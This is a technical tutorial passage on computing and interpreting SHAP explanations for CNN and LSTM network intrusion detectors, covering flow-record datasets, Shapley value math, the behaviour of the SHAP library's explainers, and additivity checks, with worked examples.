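# SHAP explanations for CNN and LSTM network intrusion detectors

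## What do these detectors take in, and what does a SHAP value measure?

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when some of it resembles an attack. The older kind compares traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly trained classifiers on examples of benign and malicious traffic instead, hoping to catch attacks that have no signature. Encryption has also encouraged this shift. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) explains that encrypted payloads leave less to inspect, so monitoring relies more on summaries of which machines exchanged how much data, and when.

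Many of these classifiers are neural networks. Two common designs are the convolutional neural network (CNN), originally built for images, and the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent design for sequences. Both kinds of detector output a label and a score but don't explain them. Even a small detector has tens of thousands of learned weights, and reading them would not help an analyst decide whether to block a machine.

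SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the method researchers most often use to explain a detector's decisions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP divides a detector's score for one connection among the measurements that describe the connection. To interpret the resulting numbers, an analyst has to know which measurements the detector received, how they were arranged, and which reference traffic the score is measured against.

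### Flow records and class scores

Machines exchange data in packets. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and have certain properties in common. These are usually the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A program called a flow meter keeps a table of open flows, identified by these five properties. Each arriving packet either updates the counters of a matching entry or opens a new one. The meter closes an entry when the connection ends, when no packet has arrived for a while (typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks), or when the flow has lasted longer than a fixed limit, often 5 to 30 minutes. It then exports one row of numbers, called a flow record.

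One long session can therefore become several flow records, and the values in a record depend partly on the meter's settings. An example from Pekár and colleagues has four forward packets, three backward packets and seven in total, so the total is redundant. Flow records contain many such overlaps, which cause problems for SHAP.

Pekár and colleagues sort the features into packet sizes, timing, volume and protocol information. For concrete cases it is easier to look at the old KDD contest data of 1999, whose feature list UCI, the University of California at Irvine, still hosts:

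- `duration` is the length of the connection in seconds.
- `src_bytes` is the number of data bytes from source to destination.
- `logged_in` is 1 if somebody logged in successfully and 0 otherwise.
- `serror_rate` is the percentage of connections with "SYN" errors, among connections to the same host in the past two seconds.

A SYN packet opens a TCP connection, and a SYN error marks an attempt that got no further. A flood of such attempts is a standard way to overwhelm a server. Unlike the other three features, `serror_rate` adds information about neighbouring connections from the last two seconds to each connection's row. Other KDD columns summarise the last 100 connections to a host, because some scans probe only once a minute and a two-second window would miss them.

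Before training, the text columns have to become numbers and the features need a common scale. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement*, whose CNN and LSTM detectors serve as a running example here, Ayan, Rashid and colleagues (2026) replaced each protocol, service and connection status with an integer code and scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1. The integer codes put the services in an order that has no meaning in itself.

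The layers of the neural network then turn the row into one raw score $z_c$ per class. Ayan and colleagues used five classes: normal traffic, denial of service (DoS), probing, remote-to-local attacks (R2L, where an outsider gains access to a machine) and user-to-root attacks (U2R, where an ordinary user gains full control). A final softmax step converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

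$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The detector picks the class with the largest $p_c$ as the label. These scores look like probabilities but reflect the mix of classes in the training data. Ayan and colleagues' training data had 67,343 normal records and 52 user-to-root records. Their CNN and LSTM detectors both reached 99% accuracy, but the CNN found only 33% of the user-to-root attacks in the test data, and the LSTM found 23%.

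### The datasets

Nearly all the SHAP work on such detectors uses a handful of public datasets.

- NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the 1999 KDD data, which came from a simulated US Air Force local network. UNB, the University of New Brunswick, lists the removal of a huge number of repeated records as its main advantage, and concedes that it may not represent real networks well.
- CIC-IDS2017 records five days of July 2017. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page describes scripted traffic modelled on 25 users, attacks from Tuesday to Friday, and more than 80 features per flow.
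- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 applies a similar recipe in Amazon's cloud. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page, 50 attacking machines ran seven scenarios against 420 machines and 30 servers.
- UNSW-NB15 mixes real normal activity with synthetic attacks of nine types. UNSW, the University of New South Wales, counts 2,540,044 records and 49 features, including the label.
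- CIDDS-001, also written CIDDS-01, holds labelled flow records from an emulated small business. Coburg University's *CIDDS* page lists denial of service, brute-force logins and port scans, plus an outside server exposed to real attacks.

The 43 columns in NSL-KDD files are 41 features, a label and a difficulty score. The difficulty score, in the last column, records how many classifiers got the row right, according to the dataset catalogue of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute.

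All five datasets come wholly or largely from testbeds. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) reviewed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* and found that most of them do too, because real captures raise privacy problems and are hard to label. They also found no agreed feature set, with some datasets offering 10 to 15 features per flow and others more than 100. An explanation based on `serror_rate` in NSL-KDD has no direct counterpart in CIC-IDS2017, where the columns mostly describe packets inside a single flow.

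### What a CNN does with a table row

A flow record is a plain list, but convolutional and recurrent layers expect an input with an ordered axis, so the programmer has to choose one. Ayan and colleagues gave the CNN an array of shape (samples, 41, 1) and the LSTM an array of shape (samples, 1, 41). Both networks receive the same 41 numbers but process them very differently.

The 41 by 1 shape is a strip. A convolutional filter of width $w$ slides along it and computes, at each position $j$,

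$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} W_k\, x_{j+k} + b\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative results to zero. *ST-GAT* (2026) gives this kind of layer as the first stage of a published cloud detector. With $w=3$, the first output on NSL-KDD combines `duration`, `protocol_type` and `service`, and the next drops `duration` and takes in the following column. The same weights $W_k$ apply at every position. On a photograph that makes sense, since an edge looks much the same anywhere in the picture. In a table, one weight multiplies a duration at one stop and a byte count at another.

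So the order of the columns matters, although it carries no information about the traffic. Some detectors also reshape each row into a small image. For one of their baselines, Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, padded 76 features to 81 and arranged them in a 9 by 9 grid, which places column 1 next to column 10 as well as column 2. *Image Classifiers for Network Intrusions* (2021), which also used images, concedes that nothing about protocols, services or states justifies treating adjacent cells as related. It proposes shuffling the columns and measuring the change in accuracy, but leaves that test to others.

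Studies of other kinds of tabular data have measured how column order affects CNNs. In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023), a study of chemical fault detection, an ordinary CNN's accuracy differed by 5.5% between an order that put correlated columns side by side and one that scattered them. The difference was only 0.4% for a variant that first grouped features by similarity. *Permutation-Invariant Tabular Data Synthesis* (2022) reports a similar sensitivity in programs that generate artificial tables and attributes it to the CNN's focus on local relations. Intrusion detectors probably share this weakness, but how strongly is unknown. Training the same CNN on the same records with the columns in a different order may therefore produce a detector that combines features differently, and its SHAP values would then differ too.

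### When an LSTM has a sequence, and when it does not

An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries two vectors forward, a memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = g^{f}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{i}_t \odot \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_t = g^{o}_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $g^f$, $g^i$ and $g^o$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. They control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much new input to store and how much to output. This design is useful when $t$ runs over many steps.

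An array of shape (samples, 1, 41) has one step. At that step $h_0$ and $c_0$ are both zero, so the forget gate $g^f$ multiplies nothing, the recurrent weights $U$ multiply nothing, and the layer reduces to

$$h_1 = g^{o}_1 \odot \tanh\big(g^{i}_1 \odot \tanh(W x_1 + b)\big),$$

with gates that depend on $x_1$ alone. That is an ordinary feedforward layer with an unusual activation. The detector may still classify well, but it has no access to earlier flows beyond what the row already contains. Ayan and colleagues, discussing the influence of features such as `count`, credit the LSTM's "temporal sensitivity to sequence-level patterns in traffic". The input shape rules this out. Whatever history the detector used came from the KDD columns themselves, since `count` is the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds.

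The practice is common. Moczkodan and Ragab examined a hybrid of CNN, LSTM and Transformer (an attention-based design) with a reported accuracy of 99.20% on CIC-IDS2017, and found that its code reshaped every flow to a sequence of length one before both the LSTM and the Transformer. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that most "temporal" convolutional detectors also classify single flows, because they slide their filters over feature columns or over short windows taken from individual flows.

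To give an LSTM a real sequence, flows have to be grouped into one. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) treats this as a separate design decision, because the grouping determines, before training, what behaviour the detector can see. Moczkodan and Ragab grouped the CIC-IDS2017 records by the five-part key, sorted each group by time and cut sliding windows of $T=20$ flows with 76 features each. Each window took the label of its last flow. Most conversations were shorter than 20 flows, so about 73% of the windows contained padding, which in the main protocol meant copies of the last real flow. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) used ten consecutive flows from the same dataset. It justifies this choice with Slowloris, an attack that holds many web connections open by sending incomplete requests very slowly. Each Slowloris flow looks benign on its own, and the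 drift is visible only across several flows.

How much the window helps depends on the data. *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Corsini, Yang and Apruzzese, 2021) compares an LSTM on real sequences of flow records with a feedforward neural network. On CIC-IDS2017, both scored above 99.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. On CTU13, a collection of botnet traffic, the LSTM scored 95.7% and the feedforward network 91.5%. Moczkodan and Ragab also found little difference on CIC-IDS2017. With F1 averaged over classes on a random split, their LSTM scored 0.776, and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that received only the last flow of each window scored 0.769.

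The input shape also determines how many SHAP values an explanation contains. For a single NSL-KDD row, SHAP divides the score among 41 values. For a window of 20 flows with 76 features each, it divides the score among 1,520 values, one for each feature at each time position.

### The Shapley value of a feature

The rule for sharing comes from Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Suppose players join a group one at a time, in random order, and each receives the increase in the group's total when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as the amount a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition.

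In a detector the players are the $M$ features of one flow $x$, and the total is the detector's score $f$ for one class. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their real values. The rest count as missing, but a neural network with 41 inputs cannot run on 12, so something has to fill the gaps. SHAP takes the filling from background data, a set of $K$ reference flows $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(K)}$. The worth of a coalition is the average score over these fillings:

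$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

where $\bar S$ denotes the features outside the coalition. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

with $F$ the set of all features. The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ goes from its background values to its real value while the features in $S$ already have theirs. The fraction in front is the share of the $M!$ joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

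When the coalition is empty, every feature comes from the background, and $v(\varnothing)$ is simply the detector's average score on the background data. This is the base value. When the coalition is complete, $v(F) = f(x)$. Along any single order the steps add up to the whole climb from one to the other, so their averages do too:

$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, though additivity is a plainer name. It also determines the units of a SHAP value. If $f$ is a softmax score, the SHAP values are fractions of that score, and if $f$ is the raw score $z_c$, they are in units of $z_c$, which have no natural scale.

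The formula is appealing because it is the only sharing rule that satisfies three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists them: the shares add up to the total and a player who contributes nothing gets nothing; renaming the players does not change anyone's share; and when two games are added together, so are the shares. Lundberg and Lee proved a matching uniqueness result for explanations of a prediction. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's share does not fall.

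The theorem takes $v$ as given, however, and does not help choose it. Two analysts who pick different background data get two different games, each with its own unique and correct Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee first defined a coalition's worth as the expected score given the values of the kept features, which amounts to an average over flows that share those values. To make computation easier, they then replaced it with an average over flows whether or not they share those values, which is valid if the features are independent. The formula for $v(S)$ above uses that simplification.

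Software approximates SHAP values for real detectors because computing them exactly is infeasible. A detector with 41 features has $2^{41}$ coalitions, about 2.2 trillion, and each one requires 100 runs of the detector with the 100 background flows that Ayan and colleagues used.

### An alert with two features

Take an invented detector with two inputs. Let $s$ be the connection error rate, between 0 and 1, and let $l$ be 1 if the user is logged in and 0 if not. The attack score is

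$$f = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.4\,s\,(1-l).$$

Errors raise the score, and they raise it further when nobody has logged in. The alert to explain has $s=1$ and $l=0$, with a score of 1.0. The background data consist of a single benign flow with no errors and a logged-in user, $s=0$ and $l=1$, and its score of 0.1 is the base value. SHAP has 0.9 to distribute. There are four coalitions:

| Features that keep the alert's values | $s$ | $l$ | Score |
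|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $s$ only | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $l$ only | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Two features can join in two orders. If $s$ joins first, it adds 0.5, and $l$ then adds 0.4. If $l$ joins first, it adds nothing, because the detector ignores the login when there are no errors, and $s$ then adds 0.9. The averages are

$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.7, \qquad \phi_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0) = 0.2,$$

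and $0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2$ gives back the score of 1.0.

The 0.7 is the 0.5 that errors contribute alone plus half of the 0.4 that appears only when errors and a missing login occur together. The other half, 0.2, goes to $l$. This even split is a reasonable convention of the Shapley value, but nothing in the detector corresponds to it. If the user in the alert had been logged in ($l=1$), the score would drop from 1.0 to 0.6, a change of 0.4 rather than 0.2. Setting $s=0$ instead lowers the score by 0.9. The two drops sum to 1.3, more than the 0.9 being explained, because each includes the full joint effect.

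A real detector with five softmax scores has five such explanations for every flow, one per class. The five scores always sum to 1, so by the third axiom the five SHAP values of any one feature sum to zero. For example, if a high error rate adds 0.7 to the denial-of-service score, it lowers the other four scores by a total of 0.7. A plot of SHAP values therefore needs to state which class it explains, since a feature with a small value for one class may have a large one for another.

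### One flow or many

Everything so far explains a single flow. Papers more often print a global ranking, which orders the features by their average importance over many flows. *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025) gives the usual recipe for an LSTM detector: compute the SHAP values of $N$ flows, drop the signs and take the mean,

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big|\phi_i^{(j)}\big|.$$

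The invented detector scores two more flows besides the alert. The second flow has errors but a logged-in user ($s=1$, $l=1$). It scores 0.6, with SHAP values of 0.5 for $s$ and 0 for $l$. The third has no errors and no login ($s=0$, $l=0$). It scores 0.1, the same as the background, and both of its SHAP values are 0. The mean over the three flows is 0.4 for $s$ and about 0.07 for $l$. This ranking is correct as an average, but it doesn't show that $l=0$ had a SHAP value of 0.2 in the alert and 0 in the third flow.

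A global ranking also depends on which flows are averaged. Ayan and colleagues ranked features over 100 test flows, for the denial-of-service score only. A random sample of 100 flows from their data would contain, on average, fewer than one remote-to-local attack, so such a ranking is little evidence of how the detector handles rare attacks.

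## How are SHAP values computed for a convolutional or recurrent neural network?

Computing exact SHAP values with 41 features and 100 background flows would take about seven years per alert at a million detector runs per second, so practical methods estimate them. The SHAP Python library, which Lundberg and Lee published with the method, has three explainers that suit neural networks. KernelExplainer samples coalitions, DeepExplainer propagates attributions backwards through the layers, and GradientExplainer averages gradients. The computation they need differs by a factor of about a thousand, they make different errors, and DeepExplainer often fails on an LSTM.

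### KernelSHAP: sampling coalitions

One shortcut is to draw some joining orders at random and average what each feature adds. Lundberg and Lee get more out of each run with KernelSHAP, which estimates all the features together. Give each coalition $S$ a row of switches, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ keeps its real value and $z_i = 0$ if it takes background values. KernelSHAP then fits a linear function of the switches,

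$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

to the coalition scores $v(S)$ by least squares, giving each coalition the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients $\phi_i$ are exactly the Shapley values when the fit uses these weights and includes all coalitions. LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear function around one prediction, uses hand-picked weights, so its coefficients are not guaranteed to be Shapley values.

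The denominator is zero for the empty and complete coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the fit must match the scores of these two coalitions exactly, so $\phi_0$ is the base value and additivity holds.

In the invented two-feature detector from the previous section, the two remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/2. The score rises by 0.5 when only $s$ keeps its real value and doesn't change when only $l$ does. Without any constraint, the fit would give $\phi_s = 0.5$ and $\phi_l = 0$, but the two values must add up to 0.9. Because the weights are equal, least squares splits the missing 0.4 evenly, giving $\phi_s = 0.7$ and $\phi_l = 0.2$, the same as before.

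With 41 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of about 0.024, and a coalition of 20 features about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Very small and nearly complete coalitions get the most weight because they show a feature's effect when it is almost alone or joins last. The 82 coalitions of size 1 or 40 account for 24% of all the finite weight.

According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer by default evaluates $2M + 2{,}048$ coalitions for a flow with $M$ features. For 41 features that is 2,130 coalitions, about one in a billion of those possible. With 100 background flows, explaining one flow takes 213,000 runs of the detector, and ranking the features over 100 flows takes 21 million. The 2,130 coalitions would be enough to include all 1,722 that keep or replace at most two features, with 408 left for the sizes in between. In their own test on images of handwritten digits, Lundberg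 and Lee used 50,000 samples for 784 pixels, where the present default would give 3,616.

A second default matters more when reading the output. Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer keeps only the ten strongest features of each explanation, which it selects with a lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. The other 31 features get SHAP values of exactly zero, even if the detector uses them. The ten remaining values must still add up to the full difference from the base value, so they absorb the effects of the dropped features. A zero may therefore only mean that a feature ranked eleventh. Lundberg and Lee found that this kind of regularisation improved accuracy for a given number of runs, but they tested it on decision trees, one of which used only 3 of its 100 features. It is much less clear whether it suits a neural network that relies a little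 on all 41.

### DeepSHAP: passing credit backwards

KernelSHAP uses only the detector's inputs and outputs. For a neural network the layers and weights are also available, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, showed how to use them. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the detector on the flow to explain and on a reference flow, and records the difference $\Delta$ between the two runs at every neuron. It then moves backwards from the output and divides the output's difference among the neurons that feed it, then among the neurons that feed those, until it reaches the features. Credit travels as a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference:

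$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}, \qquad m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

The second formula works like the chain rule for derivatives, but it applies to the whole difference between the two flows instead of an infinitesimal change. A single backward pass computes the multipliers of all features, and multiplying each by its own $\Delta x_i$ gives that feature's contribution.

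Each kind of layer then needs its own rule. For a dense layer, $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier from $x_i$ to $y$ is the weight $w_i$, and the constant $b$ cancels. A convolutional layer is also a weighted sum, so the multiplier from column $j+k$ to the output $h_j$ is the filter weight $W_k$. With a filter of width 3, a column in the middle of the row feeds three outputs, and the chain rule sums over the three paths.

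An activation has one input and one output, so all the credit goes to that input:

$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the ordinary derivative replaces the fraction. The rule solves the saturation problem of plain gradients. Once a neuron's response has levelled off, a small change in the error rate doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero even if the error rate is what drove the neuron there. The difference from the reference, however, is still large.

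The invented detector makes a convenient test. Because $l$ is always 0 or 1, the product $s(1-l)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-l)$, so a neural network with a single ReLU unit can compute the same score:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-l).$$

For the alert ($s=1$, $l=0$), the unit's input is 1 and its output is 1. For the background flow ($s=0$, $l=1$), its input is $-1$ and its output is 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The contribution of $s$ is $1 \times (0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.7$, and that of $l$ is $-1 \times (0.4 \times 0.5 \times -1) = 0.2$. Both match the exact values.

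The DeepLIFT and exact SHAP values stop matching when the error rate is 0.5. The unit's input then goes from $-1$ to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so the multiplier is 1/3. DeepLIFT assigns about 0.32 to $s$ and 0.13 to $l$, whereas the exact SHAP values are 0.35 and 0.10. They differ because the Rescale rule divides the unit's output in proportion to how far each feature moved its input, while the Shapley value divides it evenly here, since the unit outputs 0 until both features have changed.

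The error can be much larger. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a small neural network that computes the smaller of two inputs, roughly like a detector that fires only if two measurements are both high. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their alternative, RevealCancel, tracks positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half the credit, which is the exact answer. According to a comment in *deep_tf.py*, a copy on GitHub of the SHAP library's TensorFlow code, the package does not use RevealCancel.

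Max pooling, which many CNNs use to shrink their intermediate layers, passes on only the largest value in a small window. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to divide credit for that value among the positions in the window, and Lundberg and Lee answered with a fast exact formula for the Shapley values of a maximum. Suppose two neighbouring positions hold 0.9 and 0.8 for the alert, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the background flow. The maximum rises by 0.7, and the exact shares are 0.4 and 0.3, since either position alone would have produced most of the rise. The SHAP project description mentions Shapley equations for maxima, but the code on GitHub contains a rule that takes less computation. If the maximum rises, the position that holds the maximum for the alert gets the whole rise, so the shares here are 0.7 and 0, and a column whose filter output is a close second gets no credit.

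DeepSHAP is DeepLIFT with multipliers that come from SHAP values, and with background data instead of one reference. Lundberg and Lee's original version used a single reference, the average of the background flows. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced that average with a distribution of background flows. For example, take two background flows, one like the alert (score 1.0) and one benign (score 0.1). The correct base value is their average score, 0.55. Their average flow has $s=0.5$ and $l=0.5$ (half a login), and the ReLU version of the detector scores it 0.35, so explanations that use it as the reference start from the wrong base value.

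DeepExplainer, the library's version, therefore compares the flow with each background flow and averages the results. SHAP's *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, a worked example on film reviews, puts the number of runs at twice the number of background samples. For 100 background flows that is 200 runs per class, compared with 213,000 for KernelExplainer.

### What happens at an LSTM gate

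None of these rules covers an LSTM, because a gate multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent neural networks open as well. The Shapley value for two players fills the gap. Let a gate go from $a_0$ on the background flow to $a$ on the alert, while the candidate signal it controls goes from $b_0$ to $b$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_a = (a - a_0)\,\frac{b + b_0}{2}, \qquad \phi_b = (b - b_0)\,\frac{a + a_0}{2}.$$

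Each signal's multiplier is the average of the other signal over the two flows.

Suppose the gate moves from 0.2 to 0.9 and the candidate from 0.5 to 1.0 (rounded, since a tanh never quite reaches 1). Their product rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8. The gate adds $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.35$ if it changes first and $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ if it changes last, so its share is the average, 0.525. The candidate adds 0.1 if it changes first and 0.45 if it changes last, so its share is 0.275, and the two shares sum to 0.8. Multiplying each input's change by its gradient at the alert would instead give 0.7 for the gate and 0.45 for the candidate, which sum to 1.15.

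From there the credit passes through the gate's sigmoid and the candidate's tanh by the Rescale rule, then through the weights to the features. Credit also passes back in time. The multiplier from the memory $c_t$ to the previous memory $c_{t-1}$ is the average of the forget gate over the two flows. If that average is 0.9 at every step, the credit passed along the memory shrinks to $0.9^{19}$, about 14%, by the first of 20 flows. Detectors that receive one flow at a time have no earlier memory to credit, so only the products at the input gate and the output gate remain.

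The two-player rule is exact for one multiplication but not for the whole LSTM, because the gate and the candidate depend on the same features. The rule's mixed cases, such as a new gate value with an old candidate, may therefore not correspond to any input. Likewise, DeepSHAP can divide contributions exactly at every layer and still give only an approximate total for each feature.

### Expected gradients

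GradientExplainer takes another route. It picks a random background flow $b$ and a random point on the straight line between $b$ and the flow $x$, computes the gradient of the score there, and multiplies it by the distance $x - b$. Averaged over many draws, this gives the formula that innsight's *Expected Gradients* page credits to Erion and colleagues:

$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \alpha \sim U(0,1).$$

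The SHAP documentation gives a default of 200 draws per explanation, so each of 100 background flows gets about two points on its line. A new random seed gives slightly different values. *GradientShap*, the equivalent in the PyTorch library Captum, also adds random noise to the flow. It assumes that the features are independent and that the explanation is linear.

Expected gradients can differ from Shapley values because they use points on the line between the two flows. Coalitions only combine real and background values, so in the invented detector $l$ is always 0 or 1, but on the line it also takes values such as 0.7 and 0.4. The ReLU version of the detector and the original product version give the same score to every flow that can exist, and their exact SHAP values are the same too. For an error rate of 0.5, though, expected gradients are 0.32 and 0.13 for the ReLU version and 0.35 and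 0.10 for the product version. Part of this difference comes from the detector's behaviour at fractional values of $l$, which are impossible because a user is either logged in or not. A later section shows that impossible inputs are a general problem for SHAP.

| Explainer | Default work for one NSL-KDD flow (41 values) | The same for a window of 20 flows with 76 features (1,520 values) |
|---|---|---|
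| KernelExplainer | 213,000 runs | 508,800 runs |
| DeepExplainer | 200 runs per class | 200 runs per class |
| GradientExplainer | 200 gradients per class | 200 gradients per class |

### Which recurrent layers the library supports

KernelExplainer works with any recurrent layer, because it only needs a function that turns rows into scores. GradientExplainer needs gradients from the detector, which LSTMs can normally supply. DeepExplainer is harder to use, because it needs a rule for every operation between the input and the output.

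An early SHAP release added DeepExplainer support for the TensorFlow components that LSTMs use, according to a copy of the changelog at Safety CLI, and the film-review example dates from that period. TensorFlow 2 then began to bundle the operations of a recurrent layer into a single call. DeepExplainer can't find the gates inside that call, so it can't apply the two-player rule to them. An unfinished SHAP patch, marked *WIP* (work in progress), addresses this problem for the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU, a lighter relative) and the simple recurrent layer, but only when the layers form a plain chain. A user who tried the patch on an LSTM reported that the code now ran but returned gradients of zero. The developer confirmed that all the SHAP values were zero and had no date for a fix.

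The patch never made it into a release. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no new recurrent layers for DeepExplainer in any version from 0.44.0 (December 2023) to 0.52.0 (May 2026), or in the 0.53.0 release candidate. DeepExplainer therefore can't be relied on for LSTM, GRU or simple recurrent layers in TensorFlow.

For PyTorch, the additions over the same period were small, such as the SELU activation and the Identity and Flatten layers. PyTorch's built-in LSTM is one compiled block, and DeepExplainer attaches its rules to whole layers, so it probably can't apply them to the gates there either. In both frameworks, the dependable options for a recurrent detector are KernelExplainer, which is slow, and GradientExplainer, which is noisier. DeepExplainer should work with a CNN built from standard layers, but version conflicts happen. Ayan and colleagues hit errors with TensorFlow 2.18.0 and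 SHAP 0.47.1 and had to switch explainers.

### The additivity check

By default, DeepExplainer checks for faulty explanations, such as one full of zeros, that can be mistaken for a finished result. It adds up the SHAP values of each flow, compares the sum with the detector's output minus the base value, and stops with an error if the two differ by 0.01 or more. The error message in the code on GitHub lists the possible causes as rounding or that "an operator in your computation graph was not fully supported".

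Setting `check_additivity=False` suppresses the additivity error. A developer who did this to get some software tests to pass wrote on GitHub that the resulting SHAP values might be inaccurate. If an alert scores 0.9 above the base value and its SHAP values add up to 0.5, the remaining 0.4 is not attributed to any feature, and the usual bar chart doesn't show that it is missing. For an LSTM, the error is a reason to change explainers, because the most likely cause is an unsupported operation.

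Passing the check, however, is weak evidence that the SHAP values are accurate. In the ReLU example, the approximate values (0.32 and 0.13) and the exact ones (0.35 and 0.10) both sum to 0.45. The max pooling rule that gives 0.7 to one position and nothing to its neighbour also passes. The check is nearly useless for rare classes because its tolerance is an absolute number. User-to-root attacks make up 0.04% of Ayan and colleagues' data. If the detector's average score for that class is about as low, any flow that scores below 0.01 on it would pass even if all its SHAP values were zero.

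KernelExplainer doesn't need the additivity check, because its fit forces the SHAP values to add up to the correct total however few coalitions it samples. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. GradientExplainer has no option to check additivity. The sum of its values approaches the correct total as the number of draws grows, and it can report the variance of its estimates.

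### Probability or raw score

All three explainers require the user to choose which score to explain. A detector with a softmax layer has two for each class, the raw score $z_c$ and the probability-like score $p_c$, and their SHAP values can differ a lot.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the raw score rather than the probability, because probabilities saturate. Suppose a detector has one output, $p = \sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and both features are 0 in the background. With $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and $x_1$ gets the whole increase of 0.493. With $x_1 = x_2 = 5$, the output rises to 0.99995, and each feature gets 0.25. The first feature has the same value and the same effect on the raw score in both flows, but its SHAP value halves because $x_2$ also raises the score. So an alert with many strong signs of an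 attack can show smaller SHAP values than an alert with one. A global ranking built from these values has the same distortion.

The raw score has a different weakness, since it doesn't reflect competition between classes. If a feature lowers the raw score for normal traffic by 5 and doesn't change the other four, the denial-of-service probability goes up, but the feature's SHAP value for the denial-of-service raw score is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean contribution over all classes. Here the mean is $-1$, so the feature gets $+1$ for denial of service and $-4$ for normal traffic. Subtracting the mean shifts every raw score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

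With `link="logit"`, KernelExplainer averages in probabilities but reports SHAP values in log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. Log-odds don't flatten out as the probability approaches 1, so alerts at 0.99 and 0.99999, which are about 0.01 apart in probability, are almost 7 apart in log-odds. Log-odds also take the other classes into account.

The best quantity to explain depends on the use. If a rule blocks a machine whenever $p_c$ exceeds 0.9, explaining $p_c$ is useful because the rule depends on it. For comparing the strength of evidence across alerts, log-odds or corrected raw scores are safer. SHAP values from two studies are comparable only if both explain the same quantity.

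### Windows of flows

The SHAP values of a window of $T$ flows form a table, $\phi_{t,i}$, with one row per flow and one column per feature. For the 20-flow windows of Moczkodan and Ragab, KernelExplainer at its default settings would fill in ten of the 1,520 cells and leave the others at zero.

Most readers want one number per feature, and the obvious way to get it is to add up each column:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_{t,i}.$$

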